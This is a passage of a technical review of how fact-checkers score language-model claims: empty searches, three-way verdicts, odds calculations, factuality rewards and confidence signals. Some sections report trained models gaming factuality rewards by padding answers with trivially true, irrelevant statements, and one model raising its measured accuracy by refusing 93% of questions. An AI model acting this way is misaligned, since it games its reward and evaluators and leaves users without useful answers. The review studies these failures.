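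The figures in the table do not prove that relying on snippets causes errors, because the models chose when to open a page. The smallest model, Qwen3 8B, opened no pages in 76% of its searches, and it might have made more mistakes whatever it read. But a separate test supports a causal link. Walters and colleagues gave three models outdated claims about 50 athletes, first with the list of search results and then with the athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt. When Gemma 4 31B had to search, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims and opened no pages for any of those 14. It accepted none when it had the Wikipedia page. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50.

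Qwen3 8B improved less, from 16 errors in 49 cases to 8, so some misreading remained even when the model was given the page. In a further test, Walters and colleagues gave this model a prompt containing both a statement naming an athlete's old club and the page naming the new one, then measured how strongly it favoured each club at successive stages of its computation. In the failed cases, the new club led at first and the old one overtook it near the end. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer. The model's preference for the old club could have come from the statement in the prompt as well as from training.

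Relying on snippets is riskier for some facts than for others. For the athletes, the snippets included the new club in 34 of 47 sets of results and the old club in 33, so at least 20 sets showed both. Changes to drug labels appeared in the snippets for only 5 of 62 facts, so a checker would nearly always have to open the page. Athletes' transfers account for many of the outdated answers, and the overall rates would differ for another mix of subjects.

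### How stronger search agents fail

More capable agents also make many of their mistakes after finding relevant material. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,243 failed attempts by eight open models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, to answer difficult questions by searching the web. The attempts averaged 37 calls to a search engine or page reader. For each attempt, annotators found the earliest decision that led to the wrong answer and assigned it one cause.

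| Category | Share of failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | 27.2% | The agent settled on an answer too early, or dropped a better one. |
| Search coverage gap | 22.8% | It never looked for a key piece of evidence. |
| Constraint neglect | 19.1% | It accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question. |
| Unverified source reliance | 16.5% | It trusted a snippet or weak source without checking further. |
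| Entity-relation misbinding | 11.3% | It attached a fact to the wrong person, date or thing. |
| Unsupported answer | 3.0% | It guessed, and no other category fitted. |

One question asked for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two ways. No such number exists. The agent ruled out 1729 early on because it is not a cube, but then gave it as the answer, a case of constraint neglect.

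In a quarter of all failures, the text the agent had retrieved contained the correct answer word for word, usually by the time the agent made its decisive mistake. Coverage gaps accounted for 16 to 19% of failures among the agents that searched most and 29 to 33% among those that searched least. A larger share of the heavy searchers' failures came from mishandling candidates and conditions. These are shares of failures, so they do not measure how often either group failed.

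The failure categories fit claim checking only loosely. A claim already contains an answer, so a checker has fewer candidate answers to manage. Excluding failures in managing candidates, coverage gaps make up 31% of the remaining failures. Misbinding applies directly to claim checking, since it includes a judge mistaking the sculptor Henry Moore for the surveyor.

The figures also provide little information about evidence missing from an index. The annotators started with 1,674 wrong answers and discarded those they could not diagnose from the record. These included cases where the search tool returned nothing or the pages would not open. A "coverage gap" therefore means the agent did not look in the right place. Only one annotator labelled each failure, although a language model had suggested places to examine.

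Liang and colleagues also tested whether a model could diagnose these failures from the record alone, without the correct answer. Their best system, which used GPT-5.5, identified both the cause and the approximate step in 38% of cases. That is too unreliable to replace a trace based on reference evidence, but its advice was somewhat useful. When Kimi K2.6 resumed 213 failed attempts on another benchmark with the system's advice, it got 17.4% of them right, compared with 9.4% when it started again without advice.

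### Does the verdict depend on the evidence?

A trace can show that evidence reached the judge, but a correct verdict may still have come from the judge's memory. Early tests of how models use evidence often relied on artificial passages. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) used real search results instead in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their dataset, DRUID, pairs 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with up to five passages each, for a total of 5,490 pairs. One passage was the fact-checker's own summary, and the others came from Google and Bing.

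About half of the passages took no clear position on the claim or contained too little to settle it. The share was probably higher among the search results alone, because the summaries raised the average quality. A judge therefore has to recognise that many relevant-looking passages are insufficient, which artificial tests seldom require. One good passage can be enough to settle a claim, so these figures do not mean that half of the claims lacked evidence.

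The artificial tests also overstated how much models resist contradicting evidence. On those tests, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B often became less likely to reject a claim when given a passage that contradicted it, but this rarely happened with DRUID. Hagström and colleagues found that no single feature of a passage, such as its length or similarity to the claim, predicted well how much the models would use it. Both models were small even in 2024, so the results are mainly a warning about how to design such tests.

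A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge claims using a document and cite the sentences they relied on. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. A model that depends on the evidence should change its verdict to *insufficient*.

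The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how often each model gave the original correct verdict on FEVER claims. After the deletions, higher figures are worse.

| Judge | Full document | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
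| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Some verdicts that survived the first deletion may have been justified, because a document can contain a second sentence that settles the claim. That explanation is less likely after four deletions.

The two fine-tuned versions of Llama were equally accurate with the full document, but only one depended on it. Ordinary fine-tuning used no examples with the verdict *insufficient*, so it did little to teach the model to give that verdict. Deng and colleagues trained the other version on pairs of documents, one complete and one without its evidence, with *insufficient* as the right answer for the second. On unfamiliar claims about climate change, however, that version scored 75% with the full evidence, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning.

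The models in this test are also small or old, and newer judges may behave differently. The danger of answering from memory is greatest for facts that have changed. A judge that does so would get most questions about long-established facts right but could still wrongly confirm that Chriss runs PayPal.

### Testing coverage and matching separately

Developers can also change the evidence and the judge one at a time. *GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that ranks products. The system checks the claims in a product's description against a fixed set of records, such as listings, buyers' reviews and certificate registers, and lowers the product's score for claims they do not support.

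To test coverage, the researchers deleted records that supported honest claims but kept the matching between claims and records correct. With all the records in place, honest and detailed descriptions reached the top three 75% of the time. When the researchers deleted every supporting record, the figure fell to 45%, although the descriptions had not changed. Descriptions with invented details reached the top three 43% of the time. A better judge could not have prevented the drop, since the matching was already correct.

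To test matching, they kept the records and compared three language-model judges with human labels on 370 claims. The best judge detected 82% of the unsupported claims, and the worst detected 27%. All three wrongly penalised only 1% to 4% of supported claims. Weak judges therefore mostly helped dishonest sellers in these tests, unlike missing records, which hurt honest ones.

The 370 claims came from only ten product searches, and two of the three judges belonged to the same family of models. The deletions were also deliberate, so they show the effects missing records can have, but not how often a real search tool would miss them. A web checker's coverage is harder to test because its developers cannot list every page that should be in the index.

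## What an empty search does to the verdict and the score

A search is empty if none of the pages it returns bears on the claim, even if it returns ten. The right verdict is then *insufficient*, which leaves open whether the claim is true. But checkers still have to account for the claim somehow when they compute a score, and most count it the same way as a claim the evidence contradicts.

### How "nothing found" becomes "false"

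In 2024, Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 320 claims from language models' answers, using up to ten Google results for each.

| Human verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive: no evidence on at least one part of the claim | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive: evidence for and against the same part | 7 | 2.2% |

Even the first search result, usually the most helpful, supported or contradicted the claim only 35.6% of the time. The annotators' verdicts were fairly consistent, with all three agreeing on 82% of the 50 claims they all judged.

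Song and colleagues merged the last three rows into a single label, "unsupported", because the evidence contradicted so few claims. They had also tried asking language models for three verdicts, but the models did worse than with two. The merged label covers 144 of the 320 claims, and the annotators had found clear evidence against only 9 of those 144. Two labels are still common, and EAVer, which Zheng and colleagues published in September 2026, uses them too.

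"Unsupported" accurately describes what the search returned, but it is misleading to relabel unsupported claims as incorrect or hallucinated, as some researchers do. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had a model decide whether the retrieved text supported each claim. They counted unsupported claims as "incorrect" and called their share the hallucination rate. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) likewise report a 23.1-point rise in the share of supported claims as a 23.1-point fall in hallucination.

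Under the judge's instructions in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a claim scores 1 if a Wikipedia text supports it and −1 if the text contradicts it or does not confirm its details. An invented date of birth and a true one that Wikipedia leaves out therefore both score −1.

### How many unsupported claims are true?

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) collected step-by-step answers from three language models. Annotators compared each factual step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia and found that the paragraphs neither supported nor contradicted 38.6% of the steps. When the researchers looked into 40 of these steps, they found that 19 were false and 21 were correct.

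For 13 of the 21 correct steps, the paragraphs were relevant, but a reader needed further reasoning or background knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. For six, the paragraphs were irrelevant. One step contained two claims, and the evidence supported only one of them. The last step used the name "Brown" without making clear that it meant Jaylen Brown, which misdirected the search.

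Jacovi and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the unsupported cases come from imperfect retrieval. But by their own counts, the search had found relevant text for most of the correct steps, which suggests a different cause. A reader who knew a little more could have verified those steps without another search.

The sample has only 40 steps, of which 21 were correct, so the true share of correct steps could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 67%. A quarter of the steps came from estimation questions, such as how much water a school uses in a week, which the researchers included because such facts are hard to look up. The models are also long out of date.

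Other audits give lower figures, roughly a fifth to a quarter in WildHallucinations and about 35% in the audit of VeriScore by Amatya and colleagues, where the annotators agreed. The share can differ between checkers because it depends on how accurate the text was and how likely the search was to find something.

### When an empty search is evidence

Suppose, for now, that a search never supports a false claim and never contradicts a true one. Let *c* be the probability that it supports a true claim, and *d* the probability that it contradicts a false one. The search then comes up empty for a share 1 − *c* of true claims and 1 − *d* of false ones.

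The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. Bayes' rule gives the odds after an empty search:

odds(true | empty) = odds(true) × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *d*)

An empty search therefore counts against a claim only when *c* is larger than *d*. If the two are equal, it changes nothing, however many pages the checker read. If *d* is larger, it counts in the claim's favour.

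The table applies the formula to claims about Arthur Pellow, the invented architect. The probabilities are invented too, and each claim starts at 50%.

| Claim | *c* | *d* | Odds multiplied by | Probability after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellow won a Nobel Prize. | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Pellow began an apprenticeship with a joiner in 1911. | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 49% |
| No English architect had designed a round library before. | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 70% |

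If a claim says that someone won a Nobel Prize, a search that finds nothing is nearly conclusive evidence against it, because every laureate appears on thousands of pages. Finding nothing about an apprenticeship to a joiner is almost no evidence either way, since hardly any page records a joiner's apprentices. A page is more likely to refute a negative claim, such as one that there were no round libraries, than to support it. Failing to find a counterexample is a modest reason to believe such a claim, provided that the checker searched for round libraries and not just for the claim's own words.

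The value of *c* depends on the index, the search and the judge. If the index succeeds 80% of the time, the search succeeds in 85% of those cases, and the judge succeeds in 90% of the cases that remain, *c* is 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.61. Pavlíček and colleagues found that a rule applied after the judge can also turn a correct verdict into *insufficient*, which lowers *c* further.

More queries cannot raise *c* above the index's coverage, and a fifth empty search of the same index is much weaker evidence than the first.

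### Two worked cases

Two hypothetical texts, one about an obscure subject and the other about a famous one, each contain 100 claims, of which 80 are true. Claims with the verdict *insufficient* appear as "unsettled".

| | Obscure subject | Famous subject |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of supporting a true claim, *c* | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Probability of contradicting a false claim, *d* | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Supported claims | 48 | 76 |
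| Contradicted claims | 6 | 16 |
| Unsettled claims | 46 | 8 |
| True claims among the unsettled | 32 (70%) | 4 (50%) |
| Score with two verdicts | 48% | 76% |
| Precision among settled claims | 89% | 83% |

The formula gives the same shares of true claims among the unsettled ones. For the obscure subject, the odds fall from 4 to 4 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 2.3, which means 70% are true. For the famous one, they fall from 4 to 4 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 1, which means 50% are true. An empty search should lower a reader's confidence in both cases, but it doesn't justify calling either claim false.

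Both texts are 80% accurate, but no score in the table is 80%. With two verdicts, the score equals the true share multiplied by *c*, so it is too low unless the search supports every true claim. The text about the famous subject loses 4 points, and the one about the obscure subject loses 32. A measure like F1@K magnifies the loss because the number of supported claims enters both precision and recall.

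Leaving out the unsettled claims creates a different error. Precision among settled claims is right only when true and false claims are equally likely to get a verdict (*c* = *d*). Here true claims are more likely to get one (*c* > *d*), so the score is too high. It also ranks the obscure text above the famous one, although they are equally accurate.

### When unreliable pages support false claims

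The assumption that a search never supports a false claim is too generous, as the travel site with the story about Pellow's bandstand shows. Let *f* be the probability that the search supports a false claim. The formula becomes:

odds(true | empty) = odds(true) × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *d* − *f*)

Suppose *f* is 0.2 for the obscure subject. Searches now find a page that agrees with four of the 20 false claims, while six are still contradicted and 10 are unsettled. The score with two verdicts rises from 48% to 52%, which is closer to the true figure only because four false claims are now counted as true.

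The share of unsettled claims that are true also rises, from 70% to 76%. Unreliable pages have removed some false claims from the unsettled group, so an empty search is now weaker evidence against a claim. A *supported* verdict used to prove a claim true, but now it only multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *c* / *f* = 3.

A rate of 0.2 is plausible. EAVer passed 36% of the unsupported claims on its human-labelled benchmark, although that figure does not measure *f* directly, because an unsupported claim may be true.

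### Rankings

With two verdicts, a model that wrote about the famous subject would need only 51% of its claims to be true to outrank the model that was 80% accurate about the obscure one (0.95 × 51 = 48.5). Researchers can avoid the crudest version of this problem by giving every model the same prompts, but they cannot make the models choose equally well-documented details.

The choice of subjects alone can change a score substantially. When Saeed and Razniewski switched from subjects that three models had all written about to a separate sample for each model, Llama 3.3 70B's share of supported claims fell from 79.1% to 64.5%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 88.6% to 78.6%. The three models still ranked in the same order.

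In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues measured how results change when the same texts are checked against different evidence. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with five methods intended to make it more accurate, and checked the biographies that each version wrote. With web search, the original model and the four trained versions that wrote at length each had 28% to 35% of their claims supported.

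The researchers then checked the claims against the Wikipedia article on each person. These models' scores fell by about 20 points, nearly three times the gap between the best and the worst, and their order changed. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Some of the web's support may have come from unreliable pages, but the biographies were no less accurate than before. A leaderboard based on either source would partly reflect how well that source covered the details each model chose.

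### Training labels and rewards

Developers also use verdicts to decide which answers a model should imitate. Suppose a model writes two answers about Pellow, each with ten claims. In the first answer, nine claims are true, but a search supports only four because most come from archives. In the second, seven are true and a search supports six. A program that prefers the answer with more support will label the less accurate answer as better.

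For each question, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B and made a training pair from the two answers of similar length with the largest gap in VeriScore precision. Training on these pairs, after a first round of training on high-scoring answers, raised average precision from 45.0% to 67.8%. But GPT-4o chose the new model's answers over the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

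Their main method uses the verdicts as a reward while the model is learning. With *S* supported claims out of *n*, the reward for a correctly formatted answer is:

reward = *S* / (*n* + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*J*

The second term rewards detail. *J* is 1 if a language model picks the answer over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much these two terms matter.

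An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 earns 8 / 11 = 0.73 on the first term. Adding a true fact that no search can find lowers this to 8 / 12 = 0.67, exactly as a false claim would. Adding a fact that every encyclopedia contains raises it to 9 / 12 = 0.75. The term therefore rewards the model for leaving out facts that are hard to trace and including easily found ones, whether or not anybody asked for them.

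The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

| Reward based on | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

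The version rewarded for precision and detail scored best on VeriScore's measures but was the least useful, because it had filled its answers with correct general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed facts about immigration law. The reply about the garden designer Diego Suarez in Amatya and colleagues' study followed the same pattern.

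In terms of the worked cases, such a model has moved from a subject with a low *c* to one with a high *c*, which could raise its score from 48% to 76% with no change in accuracy. But the model was probably more reliable on immigration law than on Wildes, so its claims may also have become more accurate. The experiment does not separate the two effects, and no human checked whether the unsupported claims that disappeared had been true.

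Including the preference term largely solved the relevance problem. It did not change how an empty search affects the reward, because a judge comparing two answers for helpfulness cannot verify a true fact that has no traceable source.

Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published gains of any of the five methods, including this one. They trained their version for only about a tenth of the original steps, so their results are weak evidence about the full method. They found that 36% of its biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, and that the reward rose with the number of such claims. The other models that wrote at length included such claims at least as often, so the reward may not have taught the model to pad its answers, but padding would have increased its reward.

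One reward in a method called KnowRL looks up Wikipedia pages by title. Open-ended questions have no title to look up, so the reward gave the model nothing to learn from on them.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to keep three verdicts and report the share of claims that receives each. Song and colleagues gave up on three-way verdicts in 2024 because models performed poorly at the task. By 2026, GPT-4.1-nano, the small model Saeed and Razniewski used as a judge, matched a human annotator on 88% of 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia.

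A third verdict helps only if the judge uses it properly. Saeed and Razniewski instruct the judge never to treat an omission as a contradiction. In their example, the claim is that a school opened in 1920. The verdict is *contradicted* if the evidence gives the year as 1850, but *insufficient* if it shows only that the school is in Paris and teaches art.

A program then searches the judge's explanation of each *contradicted* verdict for phrases such as "does not mention". If it finds one, it changes the verdict to *insufficient*. It changed 2.3% of the *contradicted* verdicts.

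The judge still found contradictions too readily, although the paper's figures for this are inconsistent. According to the paper, the annotator agreed with 82% of the judge's 33 *contradicted* verdicts in the sample, which would be 27, but gave that verdict only 24 times in all. Both figures are below the judge's 33.

Another fix is to report the share of settled claims beside the score. A precision of 89% means less when it covers 54 of 100 claims than when it covers 92. Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL's published model on 500 short questions and, like its developers, left refusals out of the accuracy calculation. Accuracy rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% after it, but the refusal rate rose from 10% to 93% and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. A checker that leaves out unsettled claims can inflate a model's score in the same way.

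Nobody can observe coverage directly, and it is not the same as the share of settled claims. A developer could estimate *c* by running the checker on claims known to be true and about as obscure as the ones being checked, perhaps from an archive or a specialist database. If the search never supports false claims, dividing the score by *c* gives the accuracy: 48% / 0.6 = 80%. The result is sensitive to the estimate, though. With *c* at 0.5 instead of 0.6, the same calculation gives 96%.

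A developer who cannot estimate *c* can still calculate bounds. Counting every unsettled claim as false gives the lowest possible accuracy, and counting every one as true gives the highest. With *U* unsettled claims out of *n*:

*S* / *n* ≤ accuracy ≤ (*S* + *U*) / *n*

The bounds are 48% and 94% for the obscure subject and 76% and 84% for the famous one. Both ranges include the true figure of 80%, and the width of each is the share of claims the search couldn't settle.

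Bounds can also show that a ranking is less certain than it looks. Saeed and Razniewski concluded that LLMpedia was more factual than Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia from Elon Musk's xAI, after comparing the two on 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of LLMpedia's claims and contradicted 0.8%, compared with 79.1% and 1.8% for Grokipedia.

Depending on how many of the unsettled claims are true, LLMpedia's accuracy could be anywhere from 86.0% to 99.2% and Grokipedia's from 79.1% to 98.2%, so the ranges largely overlap. If half of LLMpedia's unsettled claims were true and three-quarters of Grokipedia's were, Grokipedia would be slightly more accurate. LLMpedia is still probably more accurate, because nothing suggests such a difference between their unsettled claims, but the verdicts alone do not establish this.

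The bounds hold only if the *supported* and *contradicted* verdicts are right. Suppose, for the famous subject, the search supports a quarter of the false claims and contradicts 70% of them. It then supports 81 claims in total, contradicts 14 and leaves 5 unsettled. The bounds are 81% and 86%, but the true accuracy is 80%.

### The case for penalising empty searches

If unsettled claims carry no penalty, a model could raise its score by inventing details that nobody can trace. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, 8 supported and 2 contradicted, and its score is the share of claims that the evidence does not contradict. Adding ten invented claims about private letters and lost diaries would raise the score from 80% to 90%. With only two verdicts, supported or not supported, the same addition would lower the score from 80% to 40%. Treating an empty search as a failure unfairly penalizes claims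 that are true but obscure, but it discourages this kind of invention.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested a reward of this type on the model Qwen3, using the share of VeriScore claims that the evidence did not contradict. The model learned to exploit the reward by adding correct but less relevant statements rather than by making things up, and its answers became less helpful.

Their preferred reward also ignores empty searches, but it scores the whole answer at once. The answer earns 1 if the judge finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses this reward and the VeriScore reward as the two standard methods for comparison.

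| Qwen3 8B | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge how helpful answers are. The VeriScore reward, which penalises empty searches, made the answers much less helpful, partly because the trained model shifted to general statements that were trivially true. The all-or-nothing reward left helpfulness almost unchanged.

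The model also wrote fewer unsupported claims in biographies, although the reward had never penalised a claim for lacking support. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

Extra claims add nothing to this reward, and a single contradicted claim removes all of it. If the search contradicts each false claim independently with probability *d*, an answer with *k* false claims keeps its reward with probability (1 − *d*)ᵏ. With five false claims and *d* = 0.3, that is 17%. The safest course is to write less. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting away from the original model, the answers became too short to be useful.

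But the protection depends on *d*. If a subject is so obscure that the search contradicts only 2% of false claims, an answer with five false claims keeps its reward 90% of the time. The researchers barely tested such subjects, because they had discarded every training question for which they found fewer than three documents. Their result is good evidence for ignoring empty searches when calculating the reward on well-documented subjects, but it doesn't answer the objection for obscure ones.

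A compromise is to give each unsettled claim partial credit equal to its probability of being true. In the worked cases, this would give the correct score of 80 for both the obscure subject (48 + 32) and the famous one (76 + 4). But calculating that probability requires knowing how likely the claim was to be true before the search, which an empty search cannot show.

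## Using the model's own confidence where search finds nothing

The judge could supply a claim's starting probability, since a language model learns many facts in training. If it puts the claim about Arthur Pellow's apprenticeship at 70%, it can report that figure even when the search finds nothing. How reliable the figure is depends on how the checker obtains it and how obscure the claim is.

### Measuring confidence

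The easiest method is to ask the model for a verdict or a probability, but stated confidence tends to be too high. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, the gap was 23.5 points, and it fell to 12.9 with their own measure, PCC. PCC calculates confidence from the difference between the probabilities the model gives to the words "True" and "False". The model also explains the claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and PCC lowers the confidence if the two explanations contradict each other.

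Another method is to ask the same question several times. If a program samples ten answers and groups those with the same meaning, semantic entropy measures how spread out the groups are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers date Pellow's apprenticeship to 1911, H is 0. If they split evenly among five years, H is log 5, or 1.6. A model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it, so low entropy does not guarantee accuracy.

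A probe is a small classifier trained on examples labelled true or false. It reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, so only developers with access to the model's internals can use it.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared such signals with search. The score below is the percentage chance that a method rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one, so guessing scores 50. The researchers made the PopQA claims from a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects.

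| Method | PopQA | AVeriTeC | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, stated verdict | 72.8 | 62.9 | 73.8 |
| The same with five Google snippets | 72.8 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probe | 89.3 | 66.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 84.7 | 76.7 | 81.8 |

Snippets helped Llama a lot with AVeriTeC's real-world claims but not with the other two sets. The probe's score of 89.3 is inflated because the probe had trained on other PopQA questions. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, did better from memory than Llama with snippets on all three sets.

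### Combining confidence with search

A checker can skip the search when the model is already confident, as FIRE does. When Xie and colleagues switched off FIRE's search tool entirely, its F1 score for detecting false claims with GPT-4o fell from 0.68 to 0.57 on one set of claims but rose slightly on two others (0.63 to 0.65 and 0.68 to 0.71). They suspect that those two sets contain mostly common knowledge. In another test, forcing at least one search per claim nearly doubled the search cost without improving accuracy.

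These results provide little evidence about empty searches. Xie and colleagues removed the claims that annotators labelled "not supported" from two of their four sets, and those are the claims a search is most likely to leave unsettled. FIRE also has no *insufficient* verdict. When it reaches its search limit, the model must answer true or false, so if the searches found nothing, it answers from memory and the verdict looks like any other.

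This method also fails when the model is confidently wrong. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a checker like FIRE on 63 AVeriTeC claims. The model triggered a second search on only 16 of them but got 33 wrong, so it must have been confident about at least 17 of its wrong answers. To catch such cases, PCC also searches when the model is confident but its explanations conflict. With GPT-4o, on a set of claims that require several steps of reasoning, PCC had an F1 score of 0.76 for false claims, compared with 0.66 for FIRE. With GPT-4o mini on scientific claims, FIRE did slightly better, at 0.57 against 0.55.

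Alternatively, the checker can treat the model's confidence as a starting probability and update it with the odds formula for empty searches. Suppose the model puts the apprenticeship claim at 70%. With the earlier values for this claim, a 5% chance of finding support if it is true and a 2% chance of finding a contradiction if it is false, an empty search gives:

odds = (0.7 / 0.3) × (1 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.02) = 2.26, or a probability of 69%

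The search has barely changed the estimate, which still comes almost entirely from the model's own confidence. By contrast, if the model had given a 70% probability to the claim that Pellow won a Nobel Prize, a search that found nothing would have cut that to about 4%.

The calculation works only if the model's confidence is accurate for claims of this kind and the search adds independent evidence. If the model learned the bandstand story from the travel site and the search then finds the same site, multiplying the odds for both would count one unreliable page twice.

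The third option is to report the search result and the model's estimate side by side, for example "insufficient evidence; model's estimate 70%". Readers can then see that no document supports the estimate. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar format, with a verdict of "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain" and a separate confidence score. But its basic measure of accuracy counts every "uncertain" verdict as wrong, which again penalizes the checker when a search finds nothing.

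The checker should record the model's confidence in a claim before the search. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that access to web search makes models systematically overconfident, whereas tools that run code keep confidence closer to accuracy. After a search, the model's confidence could be high just because it has seen ten pages, even if none of them mentions the claim.

Until developers have tested a model's confidence on obscure claims, reporting it separately is the safest of the three options. The odds formula uses more of the information, but it makes a badly calibrated guess look like a precise probability.

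### Rare on the web, rare in training

The main objection to all three methods is that language models learn largely from the web. A fact that appears on few pages is hard both to find and to learn, so the model's memory may fail on the same claims as the search. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues reported that language models struggle to learn rare facts, and Mallen and colleagues published PopQA, which measures each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views.

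A model that knows little about obscure subjects could still be useful if it were also less confident about them. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that models make more errors on less popular subjects, but their confidence does not fall in proportion.

This can make confidence misleading for the claims that a search leaves unsettled. Suppose a model gives each of 100 claims a probability of 80%, and 80 of them are true, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated across the whole set. Of the 50 claims about well-documented details, 48 are true, but only 32 of the 50 about obscure details are. If a search settles all the well-documented claims and none of the obscure ones, the model still gives each unsettled claim a probability of 80%, although only 64% of them are true.

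*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found this pattern in product recommendations. When the target items were unpopular, the share of Mistral's recommendations that existed in Amazon's catalogue fell from 52.1% to 28.2%, and Claude's fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. Average stated confidence hardly changed, and filtering out low-confidence recommendations reduced the share of invented products by at most 1.65 percentage points. Remembering a shop's catalogue differs from remembering facts about people, but the test shows that a model's stated confidence can stay nearly the same when the subject is rare.

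Results on PopQA are more mixed. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-4o mini was better at choosing which questions to decline when the facts were rare, scoring 0.57 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for common facts. But under the simplest scheme, which added a point for a right answer and subtracted one for a wrong answer, about 65% of the answers it gave on rare facts were wrong. GPT-5 mini had almost the same error rate when it answered questions about rare facts.

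The choice of confidence signal also matters. Vazhentsev and colleagues divided the PopQA claims into five groups by the popularity of their subjects. The probability Llama gave to a claim's wording was a poor guide to whether the claim was true for the rarest subjects, and improved as popularity rose. Llama's stated verdicts did comparatively well on the rarest subjects, and the probe did best in every group. A checker that relies on word probabilities would therefore have little useful signal on the rarest subjects, where it is most needed. Using a probe might avoid this problem.

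### Facts that the model may remember

However, training data and a search index are different collections. A model may have been trained on a museum's website that has since closed, a newspaper that is now behind a paywall, or an obituary in Dutch that an English query would miss. It may also combine mentions that no single page brings together. If so, its confidence could help with claims that a search cannot settle.

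The evidence for using the model's own confidence where search finds nothing is indirect. GPT-4.1's scores without search show that a large model can recognise many true and false claims from memory. GPT-5's relatively small errors on the lengths of obscure rivers also support this, and the undecided claims that Saeed and Razniewski found in LLMpedia may too.

None of these tests traces a remembered fact to a page that a search no longer returns. River lengths are still in Wikidata, and the subjects in PopQA still have Wikipedia pages, so a better search could have found much of what the models remembered. A direct test would ask a model about details that appeared only on pages that disappeared after it was trained.

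Old sources can also mislead. The model's memory may be out of date, as with PayPal's chief executive, and a page may have been deleted because it was wrong. Dating the claim would help with the first problem, because a checker could then rely on the model's memory only for facts that are unlikely to have changed.

### Probes trained on search results

A probe runs without search but may still depend on it, because it has to learn from labelled examples. If those labels came from a search, the probe can learn the search tool's gaps along with the facts.

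In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, quantities and citations while a model is writing. Claude 4 Sonnet created the labels by searching the web for each detail and marking it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Its instructions were to be sceptical of obscure claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" if it could not confirm them. The researchers then counted both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated. A true detail about Pellow's apprenticeship that the search could not confirm would therefore have trained the probe to flag similar details.

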